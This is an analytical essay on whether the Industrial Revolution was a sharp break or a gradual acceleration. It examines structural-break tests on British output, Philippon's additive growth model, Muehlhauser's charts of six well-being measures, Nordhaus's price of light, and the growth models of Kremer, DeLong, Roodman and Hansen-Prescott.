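These dates are less precise than they look. Crafts and Mills chose them by eye, starting from Broadberry's account, because the series violates the assumptions of the standard automatic methods. The margins of error on their growth estimates are narrow, at about 0.06 points either way after 1822, but Crafts and Mills calculated them by assuming that the dates are correct and that the trend is exactly straight between them. When they instead fitted a flexible trend to the same data, the margins were so wide that no difference in growth between periods was statistically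 significant at the usual level.

The flexible trend suggests that growth rose and then fell. Crafts and Mills found that a curve fits total output after 1781 better than a straight line. On that curve, industrial growth peaks at 3.0 percent in 1842 and GDP growth at 2.3 percent in 1857.

#### Permanent shocks

In a 1994 paper, David Greasley and Les Oxley proposed another way to recognise the Industrial Revolution, based on whether shocks to output were temporary or permanent. A bad year is a temporary shock if output soon returns to its trend, and a permanent one if output never makes up the loss and later growth starts from the lower level. They found that shocks to British industrial output were permanent between 1780 and 1851 but temporary before and after, and argued that this made the period a distinct epoch.

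Crafts and Mills found the same pattern in Broadberry's data when they used a straight trend, but not when they let the trend curve. This is a common difficulty. When growth is accelerating, output drifts away from a straight trend line and doesn't come back, which looks just like a series of permanent shocks. Crafts and Mills also think a large rise in trend growth is what makes an industrial revolution, whether or not shocks are permanent. That seems right, since a stagnant economy could have permanent shocks too.

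#### Longer samples and other series

A 2013 study by Greasley, Jakob Madsen and Mark Wohar extended the Broadberry data to 2011, allowed exactly two breaks, and placed them in 1582 and 1853. Neither date matches any that Crafts and Mills found in output per person, because the results depend heavily on where the sample ends and how many breaks are allowed. With another century of modern growth in the data and only two breaks to place, the test is less likely to place one in 1822.

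Breaks are also common in British economic history. Casson and Fry (2011), in *Revolutionary change and structural breaks*, tested wages and commodity prices from 1264 to 1913 and found breaks in nearly half the series. They linked the breaks most closely to the medieval Commercial Revolution. A break around 1800 would therefore not make that period unique.

All these tests reuse a small stock of reconstructed figures. Mokyr called the series "somewhat-questionable" in *Are We Living in the Middle of an Industrial Revolution?* (1997) and joked that economists were "beating them to death". A more elaborate test can't recover detail that the original records never contained.

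### Equal amounts instead of equal percentages

The tests above treat a constant percentage growth rate as normal. In Philippon's additive model, productivity rises by a constant amount instead:

productivity after n years = productivity now + b × n

where b is fixed for long periods. An economy that follows this rule has a falling percentage growth rate, because the same yearly gain is a smaller share of a larger total.

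For the distant past, Philippon uses British output per person, raised to the power of two-thirds to allow for capital accumulation. From 1930 he switches to American productivity. The United States overtook Britain in output per person in 1910 but in productivity only in the late 1930s. The table gives the yearly gains as a percentage of the 1930 level, along with the conventional growth rates they imply.

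| Period | Yearly gain, as a share of the 1930 level | Percentage growth at the start of the period | Percentage growth at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1650 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 1650 to 1830 | 0.105% | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830 to 1930 | 0.46% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| After 1930 | 4.18% | 4.2% | About 0.9% by 2019 |

In this account, the Industrial Revolution is the second of three breaks, and not the largest. The yearly gain rises about fourfold in 1830 and ninefold in 1930. Philippon links the 1930 break to the widespread use of electricity and the internal combustion engine.

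Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, test the rule more formally on American data from 1890 to 2022 and on data from 23 countries since 1950. They start by giving the exponential model a 90 percent chance of being better, then update that probability based on how well each model forecasts productivity ten years ahead. By the end of the American data, the additive model has a probability close to one. Its average squared forecast error is less than half that of the exponential model, and it also does better in almost all the other countries.

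That is good evidence about the past seventy years, but it doesn't extend to 1650 or 1830. Jones and colleagues find the American data up to 1960 inconclusive, and for the earlier breaks they only cite Philippon's previous work. They also accept that they can't rule out a model that curves upward less strongly than an exponential.

Philippon dropped formal testing for the centuries before 1890, and the British data could hardly have settled whether productivity grew by equal amounts or equal percentages each year, because they fit both patterns about equally well. Between 1650 and 1830, his measure of productivity rises from 0.3 to about 0.5. A straight line and an exponential through those two points never differ by more than about 3 percent. That gap is smaller than the typical random shock to GDP per person in a single year, which Crafts and Mills estimate at over 5 percent.

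His measure also leaves out working hours. Philippon acknowledges that people may have worked longer after 1650. That would have raised output per person without any gain in productivity.

The switch from British to American data in 1930 exaggerates the last break but did not create it, since American data alone also show a break in the 1930s. In those data, the yearly gain rises only about three and a half times, from roughly 0.02 to 0.07 of the 1890 level. Much of the ninefold jump in the combined series must therefore come from joining earlier data from a slower-growing country to later data from a faster-growing one.

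### Did the revisions shrink the revolution too far?

Most economic historians now accept some version of the gradualist view. Crafts, in a 2021 survey, describes the Industrial Revolution as a gradual acceleration in labour productivity that eventually led to sustained increases in living standards. On this view, the important questions are why productivity growth accelerated, how soon workers benefited, and why it slowed again after about 1870.

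Davis Kedrosky objects in *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?* that this leaves very little revolution. If growth was sluggish until 1850 and weak after 1870, economic historians seem to have "shortened the Industrial Revolution out of existence". Income per person grew faster than 2 percent a year only from 1856 to 1873. In 2013 prices, it was about £1,900 in 1750, £2,300 in 1800 and nearly £5,000 in 1900, compared with more than £30,000 today, with most of the gain coming after 1945.

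The complaint holds only if 2 percent is the right standard. That is a normal rate for a rich country in the twentieth century, but none of the trends that Crafts and Mills find in British output per person before 1822 reaches even 1 percent. Growth of 1 percent a year is slow compared with the post-war boom, but it is more than thirty times the 0.03 percent that Crafts and Mills estimate for the three centuries before 1663. Income takes over two thousand years to double at 0.03 percent a year, compared with 68 years at 1.03 percent.

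Kedrosky also wants to keep the idea of an Industrial Revolution, and suggests looking for it in technology and the structure of the economy. The share of people working in industry rose from about 34 percent in 1759 to 46 percent in 1851. New patents grew by 0.5 percent a year before 1757 and by 3.6 percent afterwards. Steam power added less than 0.01 percentage points to annual growth between 1760 and 1800, but about 0.4 points after 1850, when high-pressure engines had become efficient and widespread. On this account, invention sped up suddenly, and its effect on output came decades later.

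People at the time noticed that something had changed. Mokyr quotes Patrick Colquhoun, a Scottish merchant and statistician, who wrote in 1814 that the rapid progress of British manufactures over the previous thirty years "exceeds all credibility". He was looking at machines and mills, and could not have seen a trend in output per person that had barely started.

Although income grew slowly, Britain fed and employed a rapidly growing population without a collapse in living standards, which was a large achievement. Mokyr estimated that, without the Industrial Revolution, income per person in 1830 could have been 20 percent lower than in 1760. If so, even flat incomes would have been a departure from the older pattern.

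### Why the world curve is smoother

A sharp rise in cotton spinning could produce only a modest rise in British GDP, because cotton was one industry among many. In the same way, faster growth in one country has a smaller effect on world output. If Britain produced 5 percent of world output in 1781, when its trend growth rose from 0.60 to 2.04 percent a year, world growth would have risen by only 0.07 percentage points, far too little to detect in the surviving estimates.

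The effect became large only as other countries industrialised, which they did at different times. In a hypothetical world of ten regions that start with equal output, each grows at 0.5 percent a year until it switches abruptly to 2.5 percent. The first region switches in 1780, and another follows every fifteen years until the last switches in 1915.

| Year | Regions that have switched | Their share of world output | World growth per year |
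|---|---|---|---|
| 1779 | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |
| 1780 | 1 | 10% | 0.7% |
| 1800 | 2 | 25% | 1.0% |
| 1850 | 5 | 71% | 1.9% |
| 1899 | 8 | 95% | 2.4% |
| 1915 | 10 | 100% | 2.5% |

Every region in this example has a clean break, yet world growth rises for 135 years, partly because more regions switch and partly because those that switched early make up a growing share of the total. With estimates only about every fifty years, the individual steps would be hidden and growth would seem to accelerate continuously. World growth would level off once every region had switched, whereas growth on a hyperbolic curve would keep rising.

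Real countries did not change overnight, and the British evidence points to a transition that took decades. But the example shows why a smooth world curve is weak evidence against breaks in individual countries. Equally, a break in Britain would have had little effect on the world economy if British methods had never spread.

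## Measures other than output

People today live longer than people did in 1700, use far more energy and are more likely to have a vote. These changes need not have come at the same time as the rise in output. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, a personal project published in 2017, Muehlhauser plotted six measures of human well-being from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE and found that all of them bend sharply upward shortly after 1800. Much of the debate about the study concerns how he made the charts.

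### Choosing six measures

Muehlhauser listed what seemed fundamental to a good life, including happiness, health, income, good relations with other people and the power to live as one wants. He then looked for a measure of each that went back about three thousand years. He had to leave out happiness and relations with other people, because researchers have only recently begun to measure them.

Life expectancy at birth stands for health. GDP per person and the share of people in extreme poverty stand for economic well-being. The other three measures stand for people's power to get things done: energy capture (the food, fuel and raw materials each person uses), war-making capacity, and the share of people living in democracies.

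Muehlhauser includes war-making capacity among his measures of human well-being as a stand-in for technology. A society that can fly bombs around the world in hours can fly passengers and medicine just as quickly. The evidence for war-making capacity is also unusually good, because armies keep records and archaeologists can find forts and buried weapons.

He would have preferred to measure freedom by the prevalence of slavery rather than democracy, but gave up trying to collect enough estimates. His rough guess is that the enslaved share of humanity rose until about 500 CE, held steady or fell slightly for the next thousand years, rose sharply during the international slave trade and then fell steeply. If so, freedom declined for centuries before it recovered, and its curve is very different from the others.

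The combined chart gives each measure its own vertical scale. When Muehlhauser adds famous events, none of those before the Industrial Revolution has a visible lasting effect on the curves, not even the Black Death, which he estimates killed 9.7 percent of the world's people. A reader redrew the chart on a log scale, and Muehlhauser reports that it still shows a sharp jump between about 1800 and 1870.

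He assumes that the Industrial Revolution caused the changes, but calls this "quite plausibly wrong". He is unsure whether happiness rose with everything else, since people adapt to their circumstances. He also has too little data to compare the Industrial Revolution with the start of farming. The blog Cold Takes suggests, without much confidence, that life got noticeably worse when farming began. If so, output and welfare moved in opposite directions at the start of farming but together in the Industrial Revolution.

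### The flat part of the chart

Muehlhauser sketched much of the chart before 1800. For life expectancy, he drew a gently rising line to represent historians' view that the average lay between 25 and 30 years. His poverty estimates start in 1820, and he drew another gentle line for the centuries before. His source on democracy, the Polity IV dataset, starts in 1800, when 0.69 percent of people lived in democracies. He entered zero for every earlier year. Three of the six curves are therefore smooth until about when their data begin.

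A Twitter user, CarwilBJ, objected that several of the series project the situation around 1800 back to the beginning of time. For instance, the zero for democracy ignores the Iroquois and many other societies without a state. Muehlhauser concedes that zero is somewhat inaccurate but is confident that a longer Polity IV series would look much the same. He is probably right, but only because Polity IV rates the kinds of regime that modern states have.

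CarwilBJ also called energy capture and war-making capacity "the Industrial Revolution's metrics for itself". That is a good reason not to equate them with well-being, but it matters less for dating a break, since finding when energy use took off doesn't require assuming that more is better.

The income series has a different problem, which is that the timing of its takeoff depends on an allowance for new goods. Muehlhauser uses De Long's estimates, which put world income per person between $90 and $200 until 1800, then at $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. These figures include a fourfold allowance for new goods since 1800. Without it, the rise over those two centuries would be about eightfold instead of 33-fold. Income growth between 1800 and 1850 would be between 0.1 and 0.2 percent a year instead of about 0.8 percent, so the curve would seem to take off about fifty years later.

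### Does a log scale settle it?

According to Freitas-Groff, an unnamed reader of Muehlhauser's post replied that earlier eras might matter as much as the industrial one, because if progress was exponential, the date of its "explosion" would depend only on the scale of the chart. Other commenters checked the data and found more evidence of a change in kind.

The log-scale chart is a sensible reply to the first commenter. A jump that still appears on a log scale rules out a single exponential curve, but not a hyperbolic one.

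But a log scale suits only some of the six measures. It can't show zero, so the democracy curve can't begin before 1800. With percentages, the same history can look steepest early or late, depending on which share is plotted. Suppose the share of people above the poverty line rises from 10 to 20 percent in one generation and from 80 to 90 percent in a later one. On a log scale, the first change is a doubling and the second is a rise of only an eighth. The share below the line falls from 90 to 80 percent, a drop of a ninth, and later from 20 to 10 percent, a halving, so on that chart the later change is steeper.

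### Measures with a ceiling

A percentage can't pass 100, so one that starts near zero and ends near 100 has to speed up and later slow down, which usually gives a rough S shape. The steep part in the middle can look like a revolution even if nothing sudden happened.

Poverty is a good example. Suppose that everyone's income grows at a steady 1 percent a year, and that the logarithms of incomes follow a bell curve of constant width. Then

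share above the line = Φ((ln(median income) − ln(poverty line)) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and σ measures how unequal incomes are. With σ at 0.8, someone richer than five-sixths of the population earns a little over twice the median. The share above the line then takes about 205 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, and it rises fastest when the median person crosses the line. For centuries before that, it hardly moves.

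The date of this apparent revolution depends on where the researcher sets the poverty line. Moving it from $1 a day to $2 delays the whole curve by about 70 years, and moving it to $20 delays it by about 300. Muehlhauser mentions $5 and $20 a day as alternatives and suspects that the overall story would be the same. The curve might well keep its shape, but the date of the revolution would change.

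This example shows that the steepest point of a poverty curve is a bad guide to when growth changed. It doesn't show that the fall in poverty was an illusion, because income growth in the real world was not steady. The steepest point of a democracy curve is a bad guide too, and that curve can also jump when one populous country changes its government.

Life expectancy has a practical ceiling. By Muehlhauser's figures, the world average rose from a pre-industrial high of about 30 years to about 66 in 2000. Another doubling would take it past 130, longer than anyone is known to have lived. As countries approach the ceiling, even huge medical advances add little, because people who survive one disease eventually die of another. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that curing all cancers would add only 2.83 years to American life expectancy.

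Life expectancy rose from 30 to 66 years, a gain about seven times the five-year range, from 25 to 30, over which it may have varied before industry. On a log scale the later change is only about four times as large, because the rise from 25 to 30 is 20 percent and the rise from 30 to 66 is 120 percent.

The rise in life expectancy also came late. The economist Max Roser, whom Muehlhauser quotes, writes that life expectancy began to rise in the first industrial countries in the early nineteenth century but stayed low elsewhere. He says the world average has more than doubled since 1900, to nearly 70, so it must have been below 35 then. At least 30 of the 36 years gained therefore came in the twentieth century, long after Britain's Industrial Revolution had ended.

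### Energy and weapons

Energy capture and war-making capacity have no comparable ceiling, because a person can eat only so much, but the use of fuel and materials can keep growing, and so can the force of weapons. Both series come from the historian Ian Morris, who built them to explain why the West came to dominate the world. In *Social Development* (2010), he defines social development as a group's ability to master its surroundings and get things done, and scores it on energy capture, the size of the largest city, war-making capacity and information technology.

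The scores cover only the most developed "core" of the West and of the East, and the location of each core changes over time. The Western core stayed around the eastern Mediterranean until about 1400, apart from five centuries when it stretched to Roman Italy. It then shifted through Italy, Spain and France to north-western Europe, and by 2000 it was in North America. The series follows the leading region of each period, and Muehlhauser guesses that a world average for energy would rise less steeply.

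#### Energy capture

In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, Morris (2022) estimates energy use by combining archaeological finds, ancient texts and observations of living peoples. He compares the results with estimates that the geoscientist Earl Cook published in 1971. Cook's figures run from 2,000 kilocalories per person per day for early humans to 230,000 in North America. Cook gave no sources, but Morris kept arriving at similar numbers.

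Morris rejects the idea that nothing happened before 1800. He plots energy capture from 4000 BCE to about 1500 CE on a linear chart, where it clearly rises, and labels the chart "Something happened". He then extends the same data to 2000, which makes the earlier rise look almost flat, and labels that chart "Nothing happened".

The proportions support him. By his figures, the Roman and Han Chinese empires used seven or eight times as much energy per gram of body weight as the earliest human societies, and modern technological economies use roughly seven times as much as those empires. On a log scale the two increases are about the same size, although the first took hundreds of thousands of years and the second about two thousand.

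Morris finds that growth in energy capture sped up after about 6000 BCE, when farmers began to use ploughs, and again after the first governments appeared around 3000 BCE. Energy capture rose sharply with intercontinental trade from about 1600 and fossil fuels from about 1800. It also fell between 100 and 600 CE, and regained its Roman level only in about 1100, in China. The energy record therefore contains a large acceleration around 1800, but also earlier ones and a thousand years with no net growth.

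#### War-making capacity

The scores for war are much more subjective. Morris tries to combine the number of fighters a society could field with the range and force of their weapons, their speed, their defences and their supplies. He also allows for morale, leadership and other things that nobody can measure directly. He started from the work of war gamers, who have long tried to turn battles from different periods into comparable numbers. He accepts that any such index involves "judgment calls and potentially arbitrary distinctions".

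Morris gives the West in 2000 a military score of 250 points and no army before 1600 as much as 0.2, so the score rises at least 1,250-fold in four centuries. He finds that the increase between 1800 and 1900 was large, but that the one between 1900 and 2000 was so enormous that it is hard to measure, which puts the main bend in this series in the twentieth century. One Soviet missile of the 1960s could carry a warhead over thirty times as powerful as all the bombs that the American Eighth Air Force dropped on Germany in the Second World War.

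Morris argues that errors in the early scores hardly matter because the scores are so small. That is true on a linear chart. On a log chart, giving an early army 0.2 points instead of 0.1 is as big an error as giving a modern one 250 instead of 125, so the early part of a log chart of war-making capacity is very unreliable.

He also redraws the index with every Western score 10 or 20 percent higher or lower and every Eastern score shifted the other way. This is a fair test of which region led, but it can't test the date of a bend, because changing all of a region's scores by the same percentage doesn't change its growth rates.

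#### Comparing the bends

The table sets out the six measures, using the figures above.

| Measure | Basis before 1800 | Size of the rise | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | A sketched line | 2.2-fold | Mostly after 1900 worldwide |
| Income per person | De Long's estimates | 33-fold from 1800 to 2000, or about 8-fold without new goods | Faster after 1850, fastest after 1900 |
| Share out of extreme poverty | A sketched line | Cannot pass 100% | From 1820, when the data start; the steepest point depends on the poverty line |
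| Energy capture | Morris's estimates for leading regions | About 7-fold since the Roman and Han empires | Faster from about 1600 and again from about 1800 |
| War-making capacity | Morris's scores for leading regions | At least 1,250-fold since 1600 | Mostly after 1900 |
| Share in democracies | Zero by assumption | Cannot pass 100% | After 1800, when the data start |

All six measures are far higher in 2000 than in 1700, and Muehlhauser is right that nothing else in recorded history compares with this. But the date of the change varies more between measures than his chart suggests. The measures also aren't independent, since richer people are by definition less often poor, and both income and modern weapons depend on energy.

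### What price indexes miss about light

Any income series depends on price indexes, which economists use to separate changes in quantity from changes in price. If a household spends twice as much on light and the index shows that the price of light has doubled, the household appears to have gained nothing. If the index overstates the rise in prices, the income series understates growth by the same factor.

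In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), the economist William Nordhaus estimated how far a conventional price index understates the growth of lighting output. He chose light because people want the same thing from a fire, a candle and a bulb, so its quantity can be compared across periods. He worked out the price of illumination back to Babylonian times and compared it with a conventional index of lighting prices. Since the early nineteenth century, the conventional index has understated the growth of lighting output by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. Over nearly two centuries, that is about 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points a year.

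A price index can be badly wrong even if every price in it is correct. It may include the price of candles, then of lamp oil, then of electricity, and still miss the gain each time people switch to a better source of light. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, add that official consumer price indexes do not estimate the value of new products, and often include them only years after their launch, when much of the fall in price is over. The indexes also leave out the hours people used to spend trimming wicks and cleaning lamps.

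In a radio interview carried by WFDD, Nordhaus called the history of light "economic history in a nutshell". He said that lighting improved very modestly from Babylonian times to about 1800, and then far faster. The website Human Progress gives his estimates of how long people had to work for 1,000 lumen-hours of light. The growth rates in the last column are calculated from these estimates.

| Date | Hours of work | Annual growth in light per hour of work since the previous date |
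|---|---|---|
| Old Stone Age | 58 | |
| 1800 | 5.4 | Close to zero |
| 1900 | 0.22 | 3.2% |
| 1992 | 0.00012 | 8.2% |

Growth shows a clear break around 1800 but rises by even more around 1900. Part of the second increase comes from the choice of lamp, because the 1992 figure assumes a compact fluorescent bulb, which gave almost five times as much light per watt as an ordinary bulb of 1990. With the ordinary bulb, growth after 1900 would be about 6.6 percent a year, still twice the nineteenth-century rate.

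The timing also depends on whether researchers count the best lamp available or the lamps people used. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* presents a British series that averages over the lamps in use. In 1700, when almost all British light came from candles, a kilowatt-hour of energy gave about 30 lumen-hours. By 2000 it gave 25,000. Gas lighting gave 68 lumen-hours in 1800, less than the 80 that candles reached by 1900, and 880 by 1950. A new kind of lamp could therefore take decades to improve and to replace the old ones, which delays its effect on the average.

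Correcting the price of light alone can't change the curve for the whole economy much. If light made up a constant 1 percent of spending, the correction would add about 0.04 percentage points to annual growth, or 8 percent to total output after two centuries. Light is also an extreme case. Bresnahan and Gordon point out that raw foodstuffs have hardly changed, and that their prices really have risen many times over.

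For spending as a whole, Bresnahan and Gordon suggest imagining a choice between the Sears mail-order catalogues of 1893 and 1993. According to official price indexes, living equally well took more than ten times as much money in 1993 as in 1893. They think most people would put the figure at three, five or seven times. If the official figure is ten, these answers mean that the indexes understated growth by 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year.

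If estimates understated income growth by the same amount in every century, correcting them would make a semi-log chart of income steeper throughout without moving its corner. The correction would move the corner or add a new one only if the error changed over time, as it does in 1800 under De Long's allowance for new goods. Many of the goods that Bresnahan and Gordon have in mind, such as cars, penicillin and television, arrived after 1890. Counting their full value would raise measured growth mainly in the twentieth century, which would make the acceleration around 1800 look smaller by comparison.

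## What growth theory says about smooth and sudden change

Measurements can show when growth changed, but not why. To study the cause, economists use models, small systems of equations in which people, land, tools and ideas produce output, and some of the output goes into producing more of them. A model can show whether a proposed cause could produce the observed curve, though it can't prove what happened in 1780. In several models, technology improves smoothly for thousands of years and still makes income per person turn upward quite suddenly.

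### Better technology without higher incomes

The simplest explanation starts with land. Kremer writes total output as

Y = A × p^α × T^(1−α)

where A is the level of technology, p is population and T is land. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to extra workers, and 1 − α does the same for land. The amount of land is fixed, so T can be set to 1. Dividing by population gives

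income per person = A / p^(1−α)

Better technology raises income, and crowding lowers it. If 1 − α is one third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, an eightfold rise in population cancels out a doubling of technology. In growth rates,

growth of income per person = growth of A − (1 − α) × growth of p

Suppose population grows just fast enough to keep income per person flat, but never faster than 2 percent a year, about the peak rate of world population growth in the 1960s.

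| Technology growth | Population growth needed to keep income flat | Actual population growth | Growth of income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 0.6% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 0.9% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 1.2% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 1.2%, after births fall | 3.6% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Technology growth rises in equal steps, but income growth stays at zero and then starts abruptly. A historian with only the income figures would see a break that did not occur in technology.

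In late 2025, DeLong, in *The False Calm Before Steam*, used the same logic against the economist Steven Landsburg, who had written that "nothing happened" for the first 99,800 years of modern humanity. DeLong's index of technology is

technology = income per person × √population

This is Kremer's formula with α at one half. DeLong sets the index to 1 in 1870.

| Period | Index at the start | Index at the end | Growth per year |
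|---|---|---|---|
| 8000 to 3000 BCE | 0.062 | 0.081 | 0.005% |
| 3000 to 1000 BCE | 0.081 | 0.147 | 0.03% |
| 1000 BCE to 150 CE | 0.147 | 0.29 | 0.06% |
| 150 to 800 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.007% |
| 800 to 1500 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.056% |
| 1500 to 1770 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.17% |
| 1770 to 1870 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.33% |
| 1870 to 2024 | 1.0 | 27.1 | 2.1% |

Technology improved sixteenfold between 8000 BCE and 1870, mostly without making ordinary people much richer. Its growth rate roughly doubled around 1770 and rose about sixfold around 1870, which DeLong considers the turning point.

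The index depends on some bold assumptions. DeLong chose the square root of population as a compromise, because extra people use up scarce resources but also supply labour and ideas, and he doesn't insist on it. The choice affects how sharp the break looks. A cube root would lower growth before 1500 by about a third, because nearly all of that growth comes from population, but would lower growth since 1870 only from 2.1 to about 1.9 percent. DeLong also assumes that the stock of capital has been worth about three years' output since soon after farming began, so capital explains little of the long-run change. He leaves out luxuries, culture and what he calls technologies of domination, because he has no way to value them. The early part of the index mostly reflects guesses about population.

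Some independent evidence supports the mechanism. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) compared countries before 1500 and found that those with better technology and more productive land had denser populations but not clearly higher incomes. Their data have the weaknesses of all early population and income estimates.

Incomes can also settle at a different level for reasons unrelated to technology. DeLong (2022) points out that if women marry later or armies fail to keep out raiders, population stops growing at a higher income. A rise in living standards before the Industrial Revolution could therefore have come from changes in marriage customs as well as from inventions.

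### More people, more ideas

So far technology has simply improved by itself. Kremer's model explains the improvement. Inventing a plough costs the same whether ten people use it or ten million, so if everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a larger population produces more useful ideas for everybody. Let g be research productivity per person. Then

growth of A = g × p

In the simplest version, population adjusts at once to the level that technology can support, so income never moves. Holding income constant in the earlier formula makes population grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology:

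growth of p = g × p / (1 − α)

More people produce more ideas, the ideas let the land feed more people, and growth speeds up. With a scale effect of 1, the growth rate rises in proportion to population, so population follows a hyperbola. Kremer looked for this pattern in his regression.

In a fuller version of Kremer's model, population takes time to respond. Income would stay constant only if population growth kept rising with technology growth. But people have larger surviving families only if they are somewhat better off, so income has to rise slowly. Eventually technology grows faster than population can at any income, and income rises more quickly. Kremer also assumes that births fall once people are rich enough, for instance because a parent's time becomes more valuable. Population growth then declines and income rises faster still.

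In this model, the same equations hold before and after the Industrial Revolution, so it is not a regime change. Its most visible effect, the rise in income, still comes late and fairly suddenly.

The simplest version already faces contrary evidence. If technology growth were proportional to population, it should have risen a lot after the Second World War, and the economist Charles Jones pointed out that it hadn't. Kremer accepts a more general rule:

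yearly increase in A = g × p^ψ × A^φ

Here ψ measures how strongly research responds to the number of people, and φ measures how much existing technology helps research. Kremer shows that ψ = 6/5 and φ = 2/5 would match both the ancient acceleration and modern growth. With those values, population growth of 1 percent a year eventually produces steady technology growth of 2 percent. The model can therefore fit the end of acceleration, but it then no longer makes the prediction that made it so easy to test.

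Kremer's best additional test compares regions that had no contact with each other. Rising seas at the end of the ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If larger populations innovate faster, the larger regions should have been more advanced when Europeans reconnected them, and this was roughly true. The Old World led, the Americas had cities and calendars, mainland Australia had boomerangs and polished stone tools, and Tasmania had neither of those tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about four thousand years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120.

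Kremer also chose a value of g/(1 − α) that reproduces the Old World's population density in 1500 and calculated the densities it implies for the other regions.

| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85, by construction |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

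The Americas had over six times as many people as the model implies, and matching the Old World requires a value about six times the slope in Kremer's own regression. So the regions' ranking supports the theory better than the numbers do. There are also only five regions, and they differed in many ways besides size.

A large isolated population that stayed behind a small one would count against the model. China's failure to industrialise before Britain is weaker evidence against it, because ideas cross borders. Kremer's example is Belgium, which has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but is richer because it can use technology from everywhere. That seems a fair reply, but it means the theory does little to explain why the Industrial Revolution began in one country rather than another.

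### Stasis and explosion from almost the same start

The Tasmanians once made bone tools and then lost the skill. Kremer notes that such losses could trap a small population at a low level of technology, but thinks they matter little for the world as a whole. The losses matter much more in Roodman's model, which has several factors of production and allows all of them to depreciate.

Output is

Y = A × K^0.3 × P^0.3 × H^0.3

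where A is technology, K is capital such as buildings and tools, P is population and H is human capital, meaning skills and education. Natural resources have the remaining exponent of 0.1, but Roodman holds them fixed at 1. Each factor changes according to

yearly change in a factor = s × A^φ × Y − d × factor

The number s determines how much output goes into making more of the factor, φ says how technology affects the return on that investment, and d is the share of the factor that disappears each year. Roodman picked these values for illustration:

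| Factor | s | φ | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 0.025 | −0.5 | 0.1% |
| Capital | 0.25 | 0 | 3% |
| Population | 0.2 | −0.1 | 2% |
| Human capital | 0.04 | 0.1 | 2% |

A φ of −0.5 for technology means that discoveries get harder as technology advances. When technology quadruples, the same research spending produces half as much progress. The negative value for population and the positive value for human capital are a simple way to represent parents having fewer children and educating them more as technology advances.

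Roodman ran the model twice with population starting at 1. In one run the other three factors started at 0.03107, and the economy shrank into permanent poverty. In the other they started about 0.3 percent higher, at 0.03117, and the economy barely changed for a long time, then exploded around 1800.

Both economies pass close to a state in which each factor gains as much as it loses. This balance is unstable. With Roodman's numbers, a small departure from it doubles about every 215 years, so the economy can seem motionless for millennia while the departure is still tiny. An economy that starts ten times closer to the dividing line takes off about 700 years later.

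In this model too, the rules never change, so the Industrial Revolution is not a regime change. No special event comes just before the takeoff, because the economy has been drifting away from the balance all along. Roodman chose the higher starting value so that the explosion would come around 1800, so the model doesn't explain why it came then.

The balance in this example would become stable only if discoveries became much harder to make as technology advanced. φ for technology would have to be below −9, which means that doubling technology would make research more than 500 times less productive. Roodman's adaptation of modern American estimates gives about −3. A more serious problem for the model is that growth almost never settles at a constant positive rate when every factor depends on output, yet American income per person has grown fairly steadily for two centuries. Roodman replies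 that standard growth models explain steady growth only by assuming it, since they include something that grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. I find this criticism of the standard models persuasive, but America's steady growth is still evidence against this model.

### An old technology and a new one

Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott built an economy that changes over to a different way of producing things. In the preliminary version, Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, describe one technology as a family farm, which needs land, and the other as a factory, which doesn't. Both make the same good. Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk (2020), in *Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events*, write the two as

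farm output = A_M × K_M^φ × N_M^μ × L^(1−φ−μ)

factory output = A_S × K_S^θ × N_S^(1−θ)

The subscript M stands for Malthus and S for Solow, after Robert Solow, whose model describes modern growth. A is productivity, K is capital, N is labour and L is land. The exponents φ, μ and θ set how much each input matters (φ now refers to capital on farms). Land is fixed, so extra people lower farm income per person, whereas doubling both workers and machines in a factory doubles its output.

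Firms can use either technology at any time, and they build factories only when

A_S > (r/θ)^θ × (w/(1−θ))^(1−θ)

where w is the wage and r is the cost of renting capital. The right-hand side is what a unit of factory output would cost if factory productivity were 1. On farms, population growth absorbs technical progress and keeps wages and capital costs flat, so this threshold stays flat too. Factory productivity keeps rising until it crosses the threshold. Before the crossing it has no effect on output at all. Afterwards workers and capital leave the farms, land matters less, and living standards start to rise.

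In the 1998 simulation, less than 1 percent of capital and labour remains on farms after three generations of 35 years. Preferences, policies and the two technologies' rates of improvement never change. In the published version, Hansen and Prescott (2002) describe the transition as inevitable as long as productivity grows. The revolution is still a regime change in the sense that most output afterwards comes from a different process and grows by different rules.

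The model's weak point is its assumption that factory technology improves even when nobody uses it. In the 1998 version, factory productivity grows by about 1.2 percent a year whether or not any factories are running, which amounts to a roughly 150,000-fold improvement in the thousand years before the switch. It is hard to see who would have made those improvements. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that the model traces the consequences of technical progress without explaining that progress. The model also takes the relationship between income and population growth from data, so it doesn't explain why births fell.

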